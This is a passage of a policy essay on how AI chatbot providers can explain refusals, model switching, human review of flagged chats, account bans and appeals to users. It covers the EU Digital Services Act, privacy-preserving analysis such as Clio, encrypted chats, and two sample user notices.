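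In a separate survey, Jhaver and other colleagues asked 907 Reddit users about a post of theirs that had been removed a few hours earlier. Of these users, 37% didn't understand why. Those who had received an explanation were more likely to think the removal was fair.

Neither study assigned explanations at random, so moderators may have explained themselves mostly to people who seemed willing to learn. The results are also hard to apply to chatbots. Learning a Reddit forum's rules can help someone write a post that the forum wants, but a user who learns why a chatbot refused can either add honest context or falsely claim to be a nurse. Either makes another refusal less likely, so a provider couldn't treat fewer refusals as proof that its explanations were working.

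*How Much Information?* (Kizilcec, 2016) describes an experiment with 103 students on an online course. The students graded one another's work, and an algorithm adjusted the grades to correct for bias. One group saw only their final grades. A second group also got an explanation of the procedure, and a third got that explanation plus the original grades and the calculation.

Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless they had read the explanation of the procedure. Also showing them the original grades and the calculation removed the benefit. Among students who got the grade they expected, the amount of information did not affect trust.

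This suggests that a short explanation helps most when the result is an unpleasant surprise, as when a nurse's question goes to a weaker model. Further details could go behind a link. But each group had few students, and the harm may have come from what the extra details contained, since a disappointed student who can see the original grades has something specific to dispute. Repetition also limits the benefit, as stock reasons did little for people who were often refused.

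Trust is also the wrong way to judge some explanations. A user who learns that staff can read flagged chats may trust the company less, with good reason. If a provider tests several notices and keeps the one that produces the most trust, it might choose the one users understand least.

### When a notice makes people say less

An honest notice about monitoring could discourage users from speaking openly, including some who are suicidal. A provider could therefore argue for mentioning human review only in its privacy policy, where few people will see it.

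I don't think that argument passes the publicity principle. It depends on people in distress confiding under a false belief, when doing so could lead to a visit from the police. It also works only until they read about someone's arrest, which is a much more frightening way to learn about monitoring than a calm sentence from the provider.

A notice might even make some people more open. Christakis argues that uncertainty leads some users to share too much and others to hold back, depending on what they assume. Someone who thinks that staff read everything would be relieved to learn that people read only a small share of chats. A provider could also include the number of conversations that reviewers opened last month and the number it sent to the police. No experiment has compared notices like these with giving no notice, so it is unknown whether users would say more or less on average.

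Timing probably matters as much as wording. The privacy panel that Nezhad and colleagues tested appeared just as students tried to send personal details, and it included shortcuts to ChatGPT's training and memory settings. Students became more aware of the training opt-out and used it more. That timing works well for a warning about sharing a home address, but it would be terrible for telling someone who has just typed that they want to die that a stranger might read the message. A notice about human review belongs at the start, before the user has confided anything, with a visible icon that leads back to it.

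Teenagers who have linked their ChatGPT account to a parent's should know in advance that OpenAI may alert the parent when its software and reviewers find possible signs of acute distress. The parent gets only the information needed to help, not access to the conversation.

### Appeals and the Digital Services Act

An appeal is of little use to people who don't know what they are accused of. On its help page about deactivated accounts, OpenAI lists broad reasons such as "violence and self-harm". A user given only that reason can't tell whether the problem was a crime novel, a question about the news or a stranger using the account. OpenAI also warns in *Transparency & content moderation* that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for instance by sending manifestly unfounded notices. That might discourage an honest user who has only a form letter to argue against. If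 fewer users appeal, more mistaken bans are likely to stand. Anthropic, for example, reverses roughly one in ten of the bans that users challenge.

The EU's Digital Services Act sets a higher standard where it applies. Article 17 requires a company that hosts users' content to give a clear and specific statement of reasons when it removes that content or suspends an account for breaking the law or the company's terms. The statement must include the facts behind the decision, the rule applied, any use of automation and how the user can challenge the decision. Article 20 requires online platforms to accept complaints for at least six months after a decision and forbids them to let software alone decide those complaints. Article 21 lets users take a dispute to an independent body, although its decisions don't bind the company.

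It is unsettled how far the Act applies to chatbots. The EU adopted it shortly before ChatGPT came out, with services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind. Article 20 applies to platforms that spread users' content to the public, which a chatbot doesn't obviously do in a private chat. Anthropic publishes reports under the Act only for certain features of Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers ChatGPT as well as ChatGPT Search, the catalogue of custom GPTs, the developer forum and the video generator Sora 1. But the letter says that users may challenge "certain" moderation decisions, so some decisions about private chats may not qualify.

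Even a generous reading of the Act would leave gaps. Article 17 concerns what happens to a user's content or account, but a refusal withholds text the model would have written, and routing changes which model writes it. Bans fit the wording best, and a statement of reasons would also help most with them.

Users may learn less than they expect from the Act's transparency reports. OpenAI included warnings in its count of service suspensions, so that count can't show how many Europeans lost access. When OpenAI took several actions over one piece of content, it counted each one separately.

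In its policy on government requests for data, OpenAI (2026) promises to tell users before it hands over their data, unless the law forbids this or there are exceptional circumstances, such as danger to someone. If a legal ban on telling the user expires, OpenAI gives notice then. Its account of the referrals it makes to the police itself contains no such promise. OpenAI could apply the same rule to those referrals, delaying notice while the danger lasts, so that someone the police had cleared would eventually learn who had reported them and why.

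### Collecting less

A provider that collects less information about users has less to explain to them. *Clio* (Tamkin et al., 2024) describes Anthropic's system for analysing conversations in bulk. A model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and a model then describes each group. The system discards groups with too few people and checks the descriptions for private information before an analyst sees them. In a test on nearly 20,000 invented conversations, it reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

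Clio can reveal that many accounts are producing the same kind of spam, even when no single conversation looks suspicious. It can't replace the monitoring that leads to police referrals, because its minimum group size hides a single person planning an attack. If Anthropic traces a suspicious group back to particular accounts, those users lose the protection that grouping gave them.

Storing data only briefly limits what a hacker, a court or a future owner could obtain. But it also prevents reviewers from seeing slow changes, and OpenAI says some risks become clear only across several conversations. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account about eight months before the attack. If it had deleted everything after 30 days, it would have had nothing from that account to re-examine when it revised its criteria for telling the police.

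Encryption could go further and prevent the company from reading chats. The model still has to process the words, so this requires sealed hardware that decrypts a message without letting the operator read it. A classifier could run on the same hardware, and the model could still refuse a request or show a crisis line. But staff could not correct the classifier's mistakes or call the police. Letting the classifier release flagged chats to staff would make both possible, but the company could then no longer promise that nobody can read users' chats. It would have to tell users that staff can read the chats its software flags.

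Christakis proposes a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive subjects such as health. It would encrypt conversations, strictly limit storage and human access, and rule out using the conversations for training or advertising. But the conversations people most want to seal include those about suicide, where an outsider might be able to help. Someone planning violence could also use the mode. Christakis intends the proposals to preserve safety monitoring and accepts that they need testing.

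### Two notices

A notice can answer all five questions in a few sentences. This one is for the nurse who asked about lethal doses and got a reply from a weaker model:

> Claude Opus 5 answered this message instead of Opus 5.5. Our software switches models for some detailed questions about poisons and overdoses, including many from people with good reasons to ask. The switch did not cause anyone to read your message. You can choose Opus 5.5 again from the menu, though a similar question may cause another switch. If you think this was a mistake, you can press Report, which lets our staff read the message.

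The provider could send this notice only if every sentence in it were true. If the nurse's account history had contributed to the switch, the provider would have to tell her, because she would otherwise conclude that anyone asking her question would get the same treatment. The notice leaves out the classifier's score and the words that triggered it because those details would help someone trying to evade the classifier more than they would help her.

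The other notice is for a novelist whose chapter about a shooting reached a human reviewer. It describes better terms than providers now offer:

> On 3 December our software flagged one of your chats for possible violence. A trained reviewer read the flagged message and the messages around it, and found no breach of our rules. We have not restricted your account or shown the chat to anyone outside the company. We will delete the review copy by 2 January and will not use it for training or advertising. You can see which chat we reviewed, or object to the review, under Safety reviews in your settings.

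The message doesn't name or quote the chat, because other people may share the account or see the novelist's email. The provider sends it only after the reviewer has closed the case. If the reviewer had decided to call the police, the provider would hold the message until sending it no longer put anyone at risk.

Some of these notices would go to dangerous users whom reviewers had dismissed by mistake. In the illustration with 100 million users, reviewers dismissed 98,999 harmless users and 99 dangerous ones. If the provider wrote to all of them, about one notice in 1,000 would go to a dangerous person, who would learn that a reviewer had read their chat and suspected nothing. That person might become more careful or move to a model that nobody monitors. A provider could reduce the risk by waiting a few months before sending any notices and reporting only the total in the meantime, but the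 novelist wouldn't know during those months that a stranger had read the chapter.
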